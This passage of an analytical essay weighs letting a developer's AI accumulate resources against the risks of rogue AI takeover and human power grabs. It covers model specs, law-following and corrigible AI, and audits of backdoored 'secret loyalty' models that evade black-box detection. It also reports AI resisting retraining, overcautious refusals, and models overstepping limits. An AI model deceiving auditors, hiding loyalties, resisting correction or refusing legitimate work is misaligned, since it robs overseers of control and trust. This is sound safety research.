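
### When a licence is worth granting

Let $r_0$ be the probability of a rogue takeover if the developer restrains its AI, and $r_1$ the probability if it grants the licence. Let $m_0$ and $m_1$ be the matching probabilities of misuse, which here means that people use an obedient AI to gain lasting, unchecked control over most others. If a rogue takeover does harm $H_R$ and misuse does harm $H_M$, the expected harm is $r_0H_R + m_0H_M$ under restraint and $r_1H_R + m_1H_M$ with the licence. The licence gives the lower total when

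$(r_0 - r_1)H_R > (m_1 - m_0)H_M$

In words, the fall in the probability of a rogue takeover, times its harm, must exceed the rise in the probability of misuse, times its harm. As long as the licence does make misuse more likely, the condition can also take this form:

$\dfrac{H_M}{H_R} < \dfrac{r_0 - r_1}{m_1 - m_0}$

The left side is how bad entrenched human rule would be compared with a rogue takeover. The right side is the break-even threshold.

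To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose the licence cuts the risk of a rogue takeover from 20% to 10% and raises the risk of misuse from 10% to 25%. The licence then reduces expected harm only if entrenched human rule is less than two-thirds (10/15) as bad as a rogue takeover. If the two outcomes are mutually exclusive, the chance that one of them happens rises from 30% to 35%. The case for the licence is that it makes the worse outcome less likely, even though it raises the chance of the milder one by more.

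If checks on the principal halve the 25% chance of misuse, the licence raises that chance by only 2.5 points, from 10% to 12.5%, and the threshold rises to 4. The licence would then be worthwhile even if human rule were three times as bad as a rogue takeover.

That jump is partly an artefact of comparing a licence with checks to restraint without them. Courts and auditors could also watch a developer that restrains its AI. If the same checks halve the risk of misuse under restraint too, from 10% to 5%, the rise is 7.5 points and the threshold is 1.33. Checks may also slow the AI's growth and so weaken the protection it provides against rogue AI. If the rogue risk then falls only to 16%, the threshold drops below its original value.

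| Illustrative case | Rogue risk, restraint → licence | Misuse risk, restraint → licence | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 20% → 10% | 10% → 25% | 0.67 |
| Checks under the licence only | 20% → 10% | 10% → 12.5% | 4 |
| Same checks either way | 20% → 10% | 5% → 12.5% | 1.33 |
| Same checks, slower AI | 20% → 16% | 5% → 12.5% | 0.53 |

High thresholds are also sensitive to small errors in the probabilities. If the second row's 12.5% should be 15%, the threshold falls from 4 to 2. Nobody can estimate such probabilities to within 2.5 points. The 23% estimate for rule by fewer than 25 people, for example, rests largely on one writer's gut judgements.

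Another weakness is that the formula assumes a neutral judge. The developer's managers would suffer from a rogue takeover like everyone else, but some of them would be the rulers if humans misused the AI to take power. If they expect to rule well, or just to enjoy it, their private value for $H_M$ is small or even negative, and almost any licence will look worthwhile to them. Someone outside the company could accept the same probabilities and reach the opposite conclusion.

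The example also leaves out how one danger can cause the other. It includes only two options, though the developer and its rivals might all slow down instead.

### How bad would entrenched human rule be?

A human ruler would probably share some of other people's values. A person usually has friends, likes some of what other people make, and wants somebody's admiration. A rogue AI whose goals had nothing to do with people would have no reason to keep them alive once it no longer needed their work. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence could also be kind with very little effort or sacrifice, by asking it for proposals to make everyone's life better and picking one. Even someone with only slightly more goodwill than ill will might therefore do a great deal of good. No dictator has been in that position, since even the most powerful have had to worry about rivals, money and their own deaths.

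80,000 Hours lists several arguments of this kind but doesn't find them very convincing. AI might create so much wealth that most people could live better than today's richest, if the rulers allowed it. Autocrats censor and torture partly to stay in power, so a ruler whose power was permanently safe would have less reason to do either, although spite and fanaticism would remain as motives. And the ruler might have taken power reluctantly, because others were racing to build unsafe AI. The developer in the example fits that last description fairly well, at least at the beginning.

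A human ruler might also relent, because people feel guilt, listen to old friends and get tired of governing. A rogue AI that had learned to protect its goals from interference would be much harder to change.

The contrary case rests on the character of the people who get power and how power changes them. 80,000 Hours thinks it quite likely that the sort of person willing to seize power with AI would have other bad traits. Those who began with good intentions could abandon them without consequences whenever other people's interests became inconvenient. The Khmer Rouge, a small group with unchecked power, murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, when a Vietnamese invasion ended their rule. A regime that had used AI to dominate the world would have no foreign enemy to remove it.

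The argument that ruthless people are more likely to gain power applies more strongly to a coup leader than to the developer. A company might become dominant through lawful purchases without anyone deciding to seize power, and its managers could be fairly ordinary people. However, they would hold the most valuable position in the world for years, and the people who wanted it most would have a strong incentive to push them out.

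Cruelty also complicates the comparison, because an indifferent AI might kill everyone but would have no particular wish to make them suffer, whereas a sadistic ruler would. $H_M$ therefore has to be an average over many possible rulers. A few terrible rulers can dominate that average, so a modest disagreement about how often they gain power can reverse the answer. Suppose 95% of possible rulers would be 0.3 times as bad as a rogue takeover and 5% would be five times as bad. The average is 0.535, which is under the two-thirds threshold. If 10% were that bad, the average would be 0.77, and the licence would fail.

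Tom Davidson has argued that one person taking over the world might be even worse than an AI doing so. One reason to take this seriously is that developers work hard to train AI to be honest and considerate, while would-be dictators get no such training. If the training partly failed, an AI might pursue its own goals but still care somewhat about people.

But selection applies to AIs too. An AI that took over the world would have been willing to deceive or overpower the people who trained it, so the takeover would be evidence that much of the training had failed. The argument works better for an AI that seized power to prevent something terrible than for one that wanted more resources. Davidson said in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025) that whether one would prefer misaligned AIs to a president who had staged a coup depends on various philosophical considerations.

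### What a single ruler could waste

Even a kind ruler might leave most of the future's potential unused. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians as permanent policy. When many people share power, some are likely to question prevailing values, and their dissent may lead others to do the same. A ruler surrounded by obedient AIs and dependent courtiers may hear no serious disagreement.

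Forethought has modelled how many people would have to share power to avoid this. One of its models describes an auction of the resources of space after an intelligence explosion, in which most of those with power care mainly about things close to home and ignore distant galaxies. A few hold correct moral views and want to devote vast resources to acting on them, and a few others want the same resources for incompatible ends. If these two small groups have $B$ and $R$ members respectively, all equally rich, the future achieves $B/(B+R)$ of its possible value.

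In this model, one person with the right values can make an enormous difference, since the distant resources are cheap and few others want them. If a fraction $p$ of people have such values, the chance that a random group of $N$ includes at least one is

$1 - (1-p)^N$

When $p$ is 1 in 10,000, a group of 25 has a 0.25% chance, a group of 1,000 has about a 10% chance, and a group of 10,000 has a 63% chance. But Forethought's rough guesses for $p$ range from 1 in a million to 1 in 4. At 1 in 4, a group of ten would have a 94% chance.

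Adding people to the group in power also makes conflict more likely and increases the chance of including someone willing to destroy what everybody else values. But sharing power can help even if nobody has exactly the right values, because people with different goals can make deals to fund things they all care about somewhat. In Forethought's models, which weigh these considerations, the best number of people in power is somewhere between 10,000 and a million, although the best guess of the person who built them is that the true optimum is higher. The models treat those people as being as different from one another as random strangers. Members of real ruling groups would be far more alike, so a board of 25 executives might be only as diverse as a handful of strangers.

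If nearly all the value at stake lies in what a morally serious civilisation could eventually do with the resources of space, a lone ruler would probably lose most of it, much as a rogue AI would. Human misuse is then almost as harmful as a rogue AI takeover ($H_M/H_R$ is not far below 1), and the unchecked licence in the example is not worth granting. Someone who cares mainly about whether people alive today survive and live comfortably might put the ratio at a tenth, and the licence would then be worth granting even if it raised the risk of misuse from 10% to 90%. Two people can therefore agree about what AI is likely to do and still disagree about the licence if one gives much more weight to the very distant future.

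### How each danger can cause the other

People who use AI to seize power have to trust it with weapons, hacking or strategy. They also cannot let many others monitor it, since most of those qualified to do so would oppose the plan. To keep the plot secret, they remove checks that might have caught an AI with its own goals. To hide the AI's loyalty to them, they may even train it to deceive auditors. They may follow its plans without fully understanding them.

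Davidson described one version of this to Filan. A president believes an AI is aligned when it secretly isn't, gives it control of a robot army and uses the army to stage a coup. The coup can succeed even if the AI isn't loyal, but the president has then laid the groundwork for an AI takeover and will eventually lose power to the AI.

The break-even formula can take this into account. Suppose that in a fraction $f$ of the misuse cases the AI ends up keeping the power. Those cases then belong with the rogue takeovers. In the original example, the licence now adds $15(1-f)$ points of lasting human rule and removes only $10 - 15f$ points of rogue takeover, so the threshold becomes

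$\dfrac{10 - 15f}{15(1-f)}$

The threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.58 if the AI keeps the power in a fifth of cases, and to 0.33 if it does so in half. At two-thirds, the licence no longer reduces the risk of a rogue takeover, because the power grabs it encourages lead to as many rogue takeovers as it prevents.

An AI with its own goals might seek out ambitious people, help them defeat their rivals, and gain influence with each favour, much as Spanish conquerors in the Americas allied with some peoples against others. Institutions that stop people from seizing power would make this strategy harder.

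The licence can also go wrong without any human plot. Suppose it lowers the rogue risk to 10% if the developer's AI is aligned, but raises it to 60% if it isn't, since a misaligned AI would then have data centres, money and factories. If the developer has a probability $q$ of being wrong about its AI, the overall rogue risk with the licence is $10\% + 50\% \times q$. At $q = 10\%$ the risk is 15%, which halves the licence's benefit. At $q = 20\%$ it is 20%, the same as under restraint, so the developer has accepted a higher risk of misuse without reducing the rogue risk. After the incidents of 2026, in which a leading commercial model repeatedly overstepped its limits, a developer would need strong evidence to dismiss an error rate of that size.

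Convincing evidence that an AI is obedient would reassure the public about rogue AI, but it would also reassure anyone plotting to seize power with it. Davidson told Filan that if people widely knew that nobody had solved alignment, a sensible president would not give an AI control of the army. 80,000 Hours likewise lists distrust of AI among the reasons power might stay spread out, because would-be rulers would fear that their AI might turn on them.

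### Whether a human takeover would prevent an AI takeover

Some people draw the opposite lesson from the link between the two dangers. They think concentrating power in one developer could protect against a rogue AI takeover, because a developer without competitors would have less reason to cut corners on safety. 80,000 Hours adds that the risk of great-power war would disappear if one country held all power, and that terrorists would find it harder to make biological weapons if only one actor had the AI that could help them.

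Suppose a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value and prevent an AI takeover, which would destroy all of it. Then a world with more than a 10% chance of an AI takeover would be better off, on average, if a person took over first. In the example, that chance is 20%.

This assumes that human takeovers would replace rogue takeovers and good outcomes in proportion to how likely each was, which is doubtful. A person who seizes power through AI keeps it only if the AI hands it over, and an AI is much more likely to do that if alignment has gone well. A rogue takeover was already unlikely in that case, so successful human takeovers would mostly replace futures in which neither kind of takeover would have happened.

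It is also unclear how much a human takeover would stabilize the situation. A coup in one country would end the race between companies there, but other countries could keep racing unless the new ruler's AI was far enough ahead to stop them. A misaligned AI might leave its human partner nominally in charge for years because foreign governments would rather negotiate with a person. A country whose safeguards failed to prevent a coup would probably also have neglected its safeguards against misaligned AI.

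The race for sole control could be more dangerous than sole control itself. If the winner would personally rule the world and everyone else would be completely subject to them, all competitors have a stronger reason to take risks. 80,000 Hours thinks it is unclear whether power concentration would, on balance, reduce or worsen the other dangers of AI. That uncertainty weakens any argument for a licence that counts a monopoly as a safety benefit.

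### How experts rate the risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would carry on as usual, and then assuming pragmatic, cost-effective efforts by both to reduce the risk.

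| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The figures for power centralisation and misalignment are too close to rank. The 95% confidence interval for power centralisation alone runs from 12.1% to 24.8%. Experts also rated only the risks they knew about, so the two figures come from different, partly overlapping groups. Eighty participants claimed expertise in power centralisation and 125 in AI that pursues its own goals.

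A separate question let all respondents choose three top concerns from the whole list. Power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Misalignment was not among the five most common choices.

None of this gives values for the break-even formula. The study's category of power centralisation covers any AI-driven concentration of power and resources that leads to an unfair distribution of benefits and more inequality, which is far broader than a few people gaining lasting control over everybody else. The study also sets a broad threshold for catastrophe, which includes a financial loss of more than $100 billion as well as global authoritarian lock-in. An expert who gave a high figure may have been thinking of a handful of companies taking most of the profits from AI.

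The study also has no single category for a rogue takeover. Its misalignment category includes lesser conflicts between an AI and its users, while "dangerous capabilities" covers harm from both misaligned AI and malicious people. Adding the two categories would count some scenarios twice.

Saeri and colleagues also caution that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their peers. The experts disagreed most about extreme outcomes, which matter most here. They also answered before METR measured faster progress at Anthropic and before the UK incident with Mythos 5.

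Experts in the study expected pragmatic efforts to cut both risks, by about seven points for power centralisation and eight for misalignment. In their view, reducing one risk does not always mean accepting more of the other, although nobody asked them about letting an AI accumulate resources. They assigned most of the responsibility for reducing AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Developers and governments are also the most likely to hold a licence. One participant called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because those who build AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

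### Putting rogue AI first

80,000 Hours ranks a takeover by power-seeking AI as the world's most pressing problem, and it also puts AI-enabled power concentration in its highest-priority group. Someone who thinks badly of dictators could still give rogue AI priority if they believe that a rogue takeover would probably kill or permanently disempower everyone, while most human rulers would leave people alive and some would leave them well off. If that belief puts the harm ratio clearly under two-thirds, even the unchecked licence in the example makes sense.

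The boldest version of this view is that concentrated power is the least bad option. The reason is the danger Herd described, in which obedient AIs spread to more and more owners until one of them strikes first.

That is a serious argument against giving everyone an unrestricted superintelligence, but a weaker one for giving one to a single company, because there are many arrangements in between, including several governments that can inspect one another's systems. It also depends heavily on the AI being truly obedient and on whoever it obeys being reasonably decent, both of which are hard to check in advance.

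### Putting human power first

Davidson told Filan that AI-enabled coups were probably the second most important danger from AI, after AI takeover. He ranks them first for where extra work would do the most good, because so few people study them. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk of extreme power concentration through AI.

This ranking is about the value of an additional researcher or grant. It does not imply that human rule would be worse than a rogue takeover, so someone could agree with Davidson about research priorities and still think the developer should grant the licence.

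Davidson's argument that coups are likely is more directly relevant to the decision. He compared the risk of a coup with the risk of terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Very few people want to kill everyone, powerful people have strong reasons to stop them, and society can use AI to develop defences. But many people want more power, and AI development is already giving a great deal of it to a few people. A coup needs only some of those few to use an opportunity they will probably have anyway, and once in control they could keep power for a very long time.

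The argument is strongest when applied to a developer that has already convinced itself its AI is aligned. That developer no longer fears that its own AI will rebel, but it has to consider what people will do with an AI that obeys. However, somebody else's rogue AI could still be a danger, so trusting its own system does not remove the original reason for the licence.

Rose Hadshar notes in *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing her profile for 80,000 Hours, that some people regard human and AI takeover as two forms of power concentration and don't find the distinction particularly meaningful. Either kind of takeover could leave most people with no say in decisions about their lives and no way to remove the person or AI making them. On this view, a licence that merely changes who is in control achieves little, and the aim should be to reduce the total of the two risks, which the unchecked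 licence in the example raises.

### Rejecting the choice

Others would rather slow or stop the development that makes the choice necessary. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race between the United States and China to reach superintelligence would create three dangers: a rival might win, the race might start a war, and people might lose control of AI. Their argument is about states, but letting an aligned AI stay ahead of every possible rival also means choosing to race.

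The danger of war comes largely from uncertainty. Governments can count planes and missiles but cannot easily measure AI capability, so each side may think it would win a fight. One side may also have secretly hacked the other. AI might also let a country locate its enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence good enough to make its enemy's nuclear weapons useless. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts, even by a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that states might still be quick to fire in a crisis if they merely feared losing their deterrent.

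The break-even formula leaves out the risk of war, which could outweigh everything else in it if large enough. Racing may also change the values that the formula does include. Rivals who cannot tell whether a licence is purely defensive may cut back on safety testing, which makes them more likely to lose control of an AI themselves. In the original example, if their haste raises the rogue risk with the licence from 10% to 15%, the threshold falls from two-thirds to one-third.

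Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They want the United States to work on AI safety, both alone and with other countries, and to avoid provoking a race. If they are right about China, part of the case for a licence may be self-fulfilling, because developers who fear that somebody else will build dangerous AI act in ways that make that outcome more likely.

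A slowdown protects people only if nearly everyone joins it, since one careful developer cannot stop the others. A ban on superintelligence would probably also have to cover somewhat weaker systems, because AI that can do research could be used to build superintelligence. Whoever enforced the ban would have a lot of power, as under Herd's moratorium, but inspectors could do their job without owning the world's most capable AI.

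## Limits built into the AI itself

The most direct protection against managers who misuse a licence would be an AI that refuses to help them. The developer could train its AI to earn money, buy data centres and defend against rogue systems, but not to help anyone use these gains to rule. Coups have often failed because soldiers and officials refused to take part, and this training is meant to recreate some of that check in an AI workforce.

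### Obedience against refusal

An AI that never refuses orders offers no protection from its principal. Allowing it to refuse makes it less obedient and requires some way of deciding which orders to reject, and it will block legitimate work when it decides badly.

If attempts to seize power are rare, most of an AI's refusals could be wrongful even if it seldom makes mistakes. Suppose managers give the AI a million important orders a year, and 100 of them are part of an attempt to seize power. If the AI recognises 90% of those and wrongly refuses 1% of the rest, it stops 90 bad orders but also blocks about 10,000 legitimate ones. Fewer than one refusal in a hundred is justified, and the staff will soon ask for a less strict setting. For about half of its refusals to be justified, the AI would have to wrongly refuse only 0.01% of legitimate orders. In a system built for defence, a wrongful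 refusal could also be disastrous if it came during an attack by a rogue AI.

Refusing an order is different from resisting correction. An AI can refuse to plan a coup and still let engineers retrain it or switch it off, but the principal can then retrain it until it agrees. If the AI resisted retraining to protect its refusal, the limit would hold, but the developer would own a powerful system that nobody could correct, which is very close to the rogue AI the licence was supposed to guard against.

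A built-in limit that leaves the AI correctable can therefore delay a determined principal but not stop one. The delay is still useful, because retraining a large model takes time, computing power and, for now, engineers who may ask what the retraining is for.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models on 21 January 2026. The 84-page document is written mainly for Claude, as Mor, Abend and colleagues explain in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, quotes the passage on power. Anthropic wants Claude to "refuse to assist with actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways," and to do so "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself." Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful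 protesters and an employee who won't break antitrust law.

This clause covers misconduct at the top, which a chain of command normally does not guard against. If Anthropic's managers gave Claude a licence and later ordered it to help them escape the control of courts and voters, Claude's own instructions would be to refuse.

OpenAI relies more on written rules about what its models may do and who may authorise it. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) promises that nobody will use its models for mass surveillance, for weapons of mass destruction or for "eroding participation in civic processes." It forbids models to gather computing power, data, credentials or other resources as a goal of their own. It also lists resource acquisition, along with hacking and deception, among the high-risk activities that are "always prohibited unless explicitly authorized by applicable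 instructions."

The rule allows an AI to accumulate resources only with explicit authorisation. The AI's principal can give that authorisation, so the rule would stop the AI from accumulating resources on its own initiative but not on its principal's orders.

OpenAI attaches conditions to any such grant of autonomy. The user and the AI must agree on which goals the AI may pursue, what it may spend and when it must ask for approval. A timer stops the work until somebody confirms a new grant, and any other agents the AI employs must follow the same terms. These conditions would make a grant much easier to supervise, but the supervisor is the principal, who can extend the timer and raise the budget.

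The 2025 rules also bar models from acting as enforcers of law or morality, including by whistleblowing. A model that recognised a coup could refuse to help, but it could not warn anyone on its own initiative. OpenAI says it uses automated monitoring and human reviewers, and may refer serious threats to the police. That could expose a customer's plot, but OpenAI's managers control the monitoring and could interfere with it if the plot were their own.

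OpenAI replaced these rules on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the new version around five values, among them faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the chain of command and the promises about severe harms essentially unchanged. The top-level rules now put more emphasis on not breaking applicable laws. A new section tells models to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to report signs that oversight has been compromised. Another new rule forbids getting around a prohibition by delegating the work, which matters for an AI that runs thousands of copies.

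OpenAI also warns in the new text against a model that "privately decides" what a person really wants or what a future society should choose. The model may point out consequences, but its prediction of what people would eventually decide does not count as their decision. Mowshowitz thinks the contrast with Anthropic has widened, since OpenAI writes rules for what a model does while Anthropic tries to shape its character. A model guided by character might detect a kind of power grab that no rule describes. It might also detect one where none exists, and outsiders would find it harder to predict which orders it will reject.

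### Obeying the law above the developer

Cotra proposes requiring companies to build models that put the law above the company's own orders, rather than relying on the company's rules or the AI's character. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues call such a system law-following AI. They contrast it with an AI henchman, which is loyal to its principal and would break the law for them.

The law has some advantages as a standard. The developer doesn't write it, everyone can read it, and courts settle disputes about what it means. It is also far more detailed than an instruction to avoid illegitimate power. Bribery, hacking, fraud and armed rebellion are already crimes nearly everywhere, so a law-following AI would refuse to help with most routes to a coup without needing a theory of legitimate power.

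Requiring an AI to obey the law offers the least protection when its principal can influence the law. A president with a loyal legislature could have the statutes changed before giving orders that would have been illegal. An autocrat might not have to change anything. Laws also conflict between countries, so an AI that runs businesses in fifty countries needs some rule for deciding which laws to obey.

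Lawmakers also wrote most existing law for people, who are slow, few in number and afraid of prison. An AI that can read every statute and test a million corporate structures might find ways to gain power that are legal only because no legislator anticipated them.

### Winning every market lawfully

Suppose the owner of a licensed AI tells it to keep winning markets by lawful means. The AI makes 500 purchases, each of which adds 0.1 percentage points to the owner's share of the national economy. No single purchase looks like a seizure of power, but together they raise the share from 1% to 51%. An AI that judged each purchase separately would approve all 500, while one that checked the owner's total share against a 25% limit would stop after 240.

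Whether a refusal clause covers this case depends on what makes power illegitimate. Under one definition, power is illegitimate if its holder got it by force, fraud or breaking the rules. Anthropic's example of the employee who won't break antitrust law fits this definition, but a company that grows by selling better products has broken no rules. Under the other definition, power becomes illegitimate once nobody can check it, however its holder got it. The table shows how four designs would respond if each worked as intended.

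| The owner's order | Refuse illegitimate methods | Refuse unchecked power | Obey the law first | Corrigibility only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy another supplier at a fair price | Obeys | Obeys until the total is too high | Obeys | Obeys |
| Lobby openly against a break-up law | Obeys | Refuses if the owner is already dominant | Obeys | Obeys |
| Illegally hide holdings from regulators | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Warns, then obeys |
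| Ignore a court order to sell companies | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Warns, then obeys |

Only an AI that refuses unchecked power would object to the accumulation itself. It would have to choose a limit that no legislature has set and refuse something its owner has a legal right to do. Many people, including some who dislike the owner, would object to an AI making competition policy.

The AI would also have to know how much its owner has acquired in total. Each copy of the AI may see only its own deal, and the owner can have one group of copies buy banks while another buys shipping lines. Adding up the purchases requires a shared record, which the owner controls unless somebody else has a right to it.

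A law-following AI would let its owner become dominant but would help a government respond. If the legislature passed a break-up law, the AI would have to comply, so the owner could not use it to defy the courts. This protection is substantial while legislators remain independent, but much weaker if the owner's companies already provide a large part of the government's revenue and the AI has spent years lobbying lawfully.

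OpenAI's 2025 rules would probably allow the purchases too, since the owner has authorised them. The company tells models not to impose moral judgements on lawful requests, such as one for a tobacco company's business plan. The rules would restrict the political activity more. They forbid content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups, and OpenAI's separate usage policies barred customers from using its models for lobbying.

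### Making corrigibility the only goal

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would leave out all of these limits. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in October 2025, he proposed training an AI to have no moral values and no goal of avoiding harm. Its only aim would be corrigibility, which means keeping its human operators able to correct it and shut it down. He calls the plan Corrigibility as a Singular Target.

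Like Soares and colleagues, Harms worries that an AI with any goal other than corrigibility has a reason to resist correction. Earlier researchers tried to add corrigibility as a constraint on such a goal, but Harms thinks that combination is fragile. His argument also applies to refusal clauses, because an AI that cares about preventing illegitimate power has a reason to resist retraining that might make it stop caring.

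He also thinks current training already rewards models for persisting, acquiring resources and not being shut down. A licence would add much more reward for acquiring resources. An AI trained for years to out-build every rival might learn to value building for its own sake, whatever its developer intended.

An AI whose only goal is corrigibility would not start accumulating resources on its own. Harms expects it to treat any large change to the world as bad until its principal has approved it. But it would accumulate resources if its principal allowed it to, and it would use them against the public if ordered to. Harms considers such misuse a serious problem, but one that is better understood than giving an AI the wrong goals. His solution is to choose wise and benevolent representatives as the AI's principals. He has imagined a group of about five people whom governments would choose for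 their wisdom, kindness and stability.

Critics doubt that governments would choose such people, or that anyone could. Choosing a ruler raises some of the same difficulties as training an AI. Nobody has a reliable test for wisdom, a person who behaves well in interviews may behave differently with absolute power, and ambitious candidates will try to deceive whoever is selecting. Harms concedes much of this and doesn't trust governments to make the choice. He thinks he might find suitable people himself, given a year and plenty of money, but not if others were trying to manipulate him, as they certainly would with control of the world at stake. If nobody can find good principals, he thinks the plan fails and the world should stop developing more capable AI.

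Another objection is that corrigibility itself requires value judgments. A corrigible AI must not manipulate its principal, so it has to distinguish manipulation from honest advice. As the AI becomes more persuasive, that distinction may become as hard to specify as morality itself. Defenders of corrigibility reply that not interfering is easier to learn than doing good, because an AI in doubt can do nothing. They add that mistaken values could be permanent. For example, an AI trained imperfectly to oppose concentrated power might block an elected government from responding to a plague, then prevent anyone from correcting the AI.

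Both sides have a point, but the developer considering a licence fits Harms's plan poorly. Its managers are in charge because they founded the company or rose through it, not because anyone selected them for their wisdom, and their successors will be whoever wins the next struggle for control. Making the company's AI purely corrigible would remove its built-in protection against misuse but would not supply the trustworthy principals that the plan relies on instead.

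Harms himself calls the plan "extremely dangerous" and would prefer to slow down. When he spoke to Wiblin, essentially nobody had tested it, and there were no benchmarks or training runs to show whether a model with this single goal behaves as he expects.

### How the people in charge could remove a limit

A developer that wants to remove a limit can start by editing the rules. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic does not say who is in charge of changing the document or who must approve changes. He thinks it is too early to make amendments difficult, since the text is at best a second draft and will need corrections. But while amendments are easy, managers can also easily delete the limits.

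OpenAI's update is a mild example of how a company can change the rank of a safety rule by its own decision. The instruction to limit side effects, which comes close to a general rule of restraint, used to be a top-level rule that no user could override. In October 2026 OpenAI made it a default that users can override explicitly. Nothing suggests a bad motive, and Mowshowitz reports an AI model's opinion that this changes little in practice, because users could already authorise most side effects.

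Managers could also use a model that the rules don't cover. Anthropic wrote its constitution for Claude's mainline, general-purpose models. OpenAI says in the 2025 Spec that "rail free" models, which can produce restricted content, are very useful for safety testing, while the models it deploys publicly should follow the rules. Both companies have reasonable uses for models outside the rules, but an AI that accumulates resources for its developer might never be a public product, so a promise about public products would not cover it.

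Cotra would require companies to sell access to any model they use internally, which would let outsiders examine the same system that managers rely on. She also wants internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train the model to obey someone rather than the law. For example, a company could require several people to approve each training run. Cotra thinks a third party would have to verify compliance with both requirements.

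Some limits can even be adjusted while the model is running. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 documents that illustrate the principles in Claude's constitution, such as difficult requests for advice and stories about an AI. It wrote a similar number based on a handbook about careful work that contained no moral values. They trained small add-ons for other models on each set and subtracted one from the other, to isolate the effect of the values. For one version of the method, the adjusted model is

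$W' = W + \alpha(\Delta_C - \Delta_K)$

Here $W$ stands for the model's original parameters, $\Delta_C$ for the change learned from the constitution documents, and $\Delta_K$ for the change learned from the handbook. Whoever runs the model chooses $\alpha$, which sets the strength of the effect.

At $\alpha = 1$, the add-ons raised a small model's success in resisting multi-turn jailbreaks, in which a user leads the model towards a harmful answer over several messages, by about 30 percentage points. Their training included no harmful requests, which suggests that training on broad principles can carry over to situations nobody listed. The add-ons also raised the model's refusal rate for harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points on two tests of excessive caution, so protection and usefulness do conflict in practice.

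Lowet and Kurzeja present the adjustable strength as a safety feature, because a company could turn it up when a conversation looks suspicious. The company could also turn it down for a favoured user, and setting it to zero ($\alpha = 0$) removes the added protection without any retraining. A limit trained into the whole model can't be adjusted this easily, but it may not be secure either. The add-ons trained only on the careful-work handbook made models easier to jailbreak, though the handbook contained nothing harmful. A developer that gave its AI extra training in contracts and chip purchasing might accidentally weaken the AI's refusals.

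These experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. They also measured resistance to harmful requests and to familiar kinds of misbehaviour, which is only indirect evidence about power grabs. An order that helps a power grab may come from the AI's legitimate principal, in ordinary business language, as one step in a project lasting years. Watching how a model acts is better evidence than asking whether it would help with a coup, since models in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations often took actions that they called harmful when asked about them.

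Managers who control what the model reads may not need to change its training, because they can put a hidden instruction in front of every conversation. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* cites the company's promise never to use such instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes principles Sam Altman published that year, in which OpenAI publicly opposes concentrated power. Employees and journalists can use these promises to hold the company to account, but the promises don't create any safeguard inside the model if its managers decide to break them.

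### What audits for secret loyalties have found

Openly removing a limit would be risky for a plotter, because anyone who used the model could notice that it no longer refused. The plotter would be safer leaving the refusals in place for everyone except one person. Testers could then ask for help with many imaginary coups and be refused every time. To find the exception, they would have to guess whom the AI serves and how it recognises that person.

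Such a secret loyalty is harder to look for than an ordinary backdoor. An attacker creates a backdoor by training a model to respond in a fixed way to a fixed trigger, for instance by writing insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a certain year. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that with a secret loyalty the attacker supplies only a general goal, such as advancing somebody's interests, and the model works out how to pursue it in each situation. Auditors therefore cannot search for one suspicious phrase or one forbidden output.

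In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Lamerton and Roger built models of this kind to see whether auditors could catch them. They trained three sizes of Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to encourage users to take extreme and harmful actions that favoured one politician, but only under narrow conditions. At other times the models behaved like normal assistants.

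The audits were black-box, meaning auditors could study the models' answers but not their internal workings. In one method, auditors supplied the opening words of an answer and let the model continue. In another, an AI auditor questioned the model. Lamerton and Roger repeated the audits at five levels of access and background knowledge. When auditors didn't know whom the model served, they could hardly distinguish it from an ordinary model. Knowing the politician's name helped, but detection rates remained low overall. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, direct questioning never succeeded, even when auditors knew the general structure of the loyalty.

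Simple arithmetic explains part of the difficulty. If a loyalty affects one conversation in 100,000, an auditor who samples 10,000 at random has only about a 10% chance of seeing it once:

$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.095$

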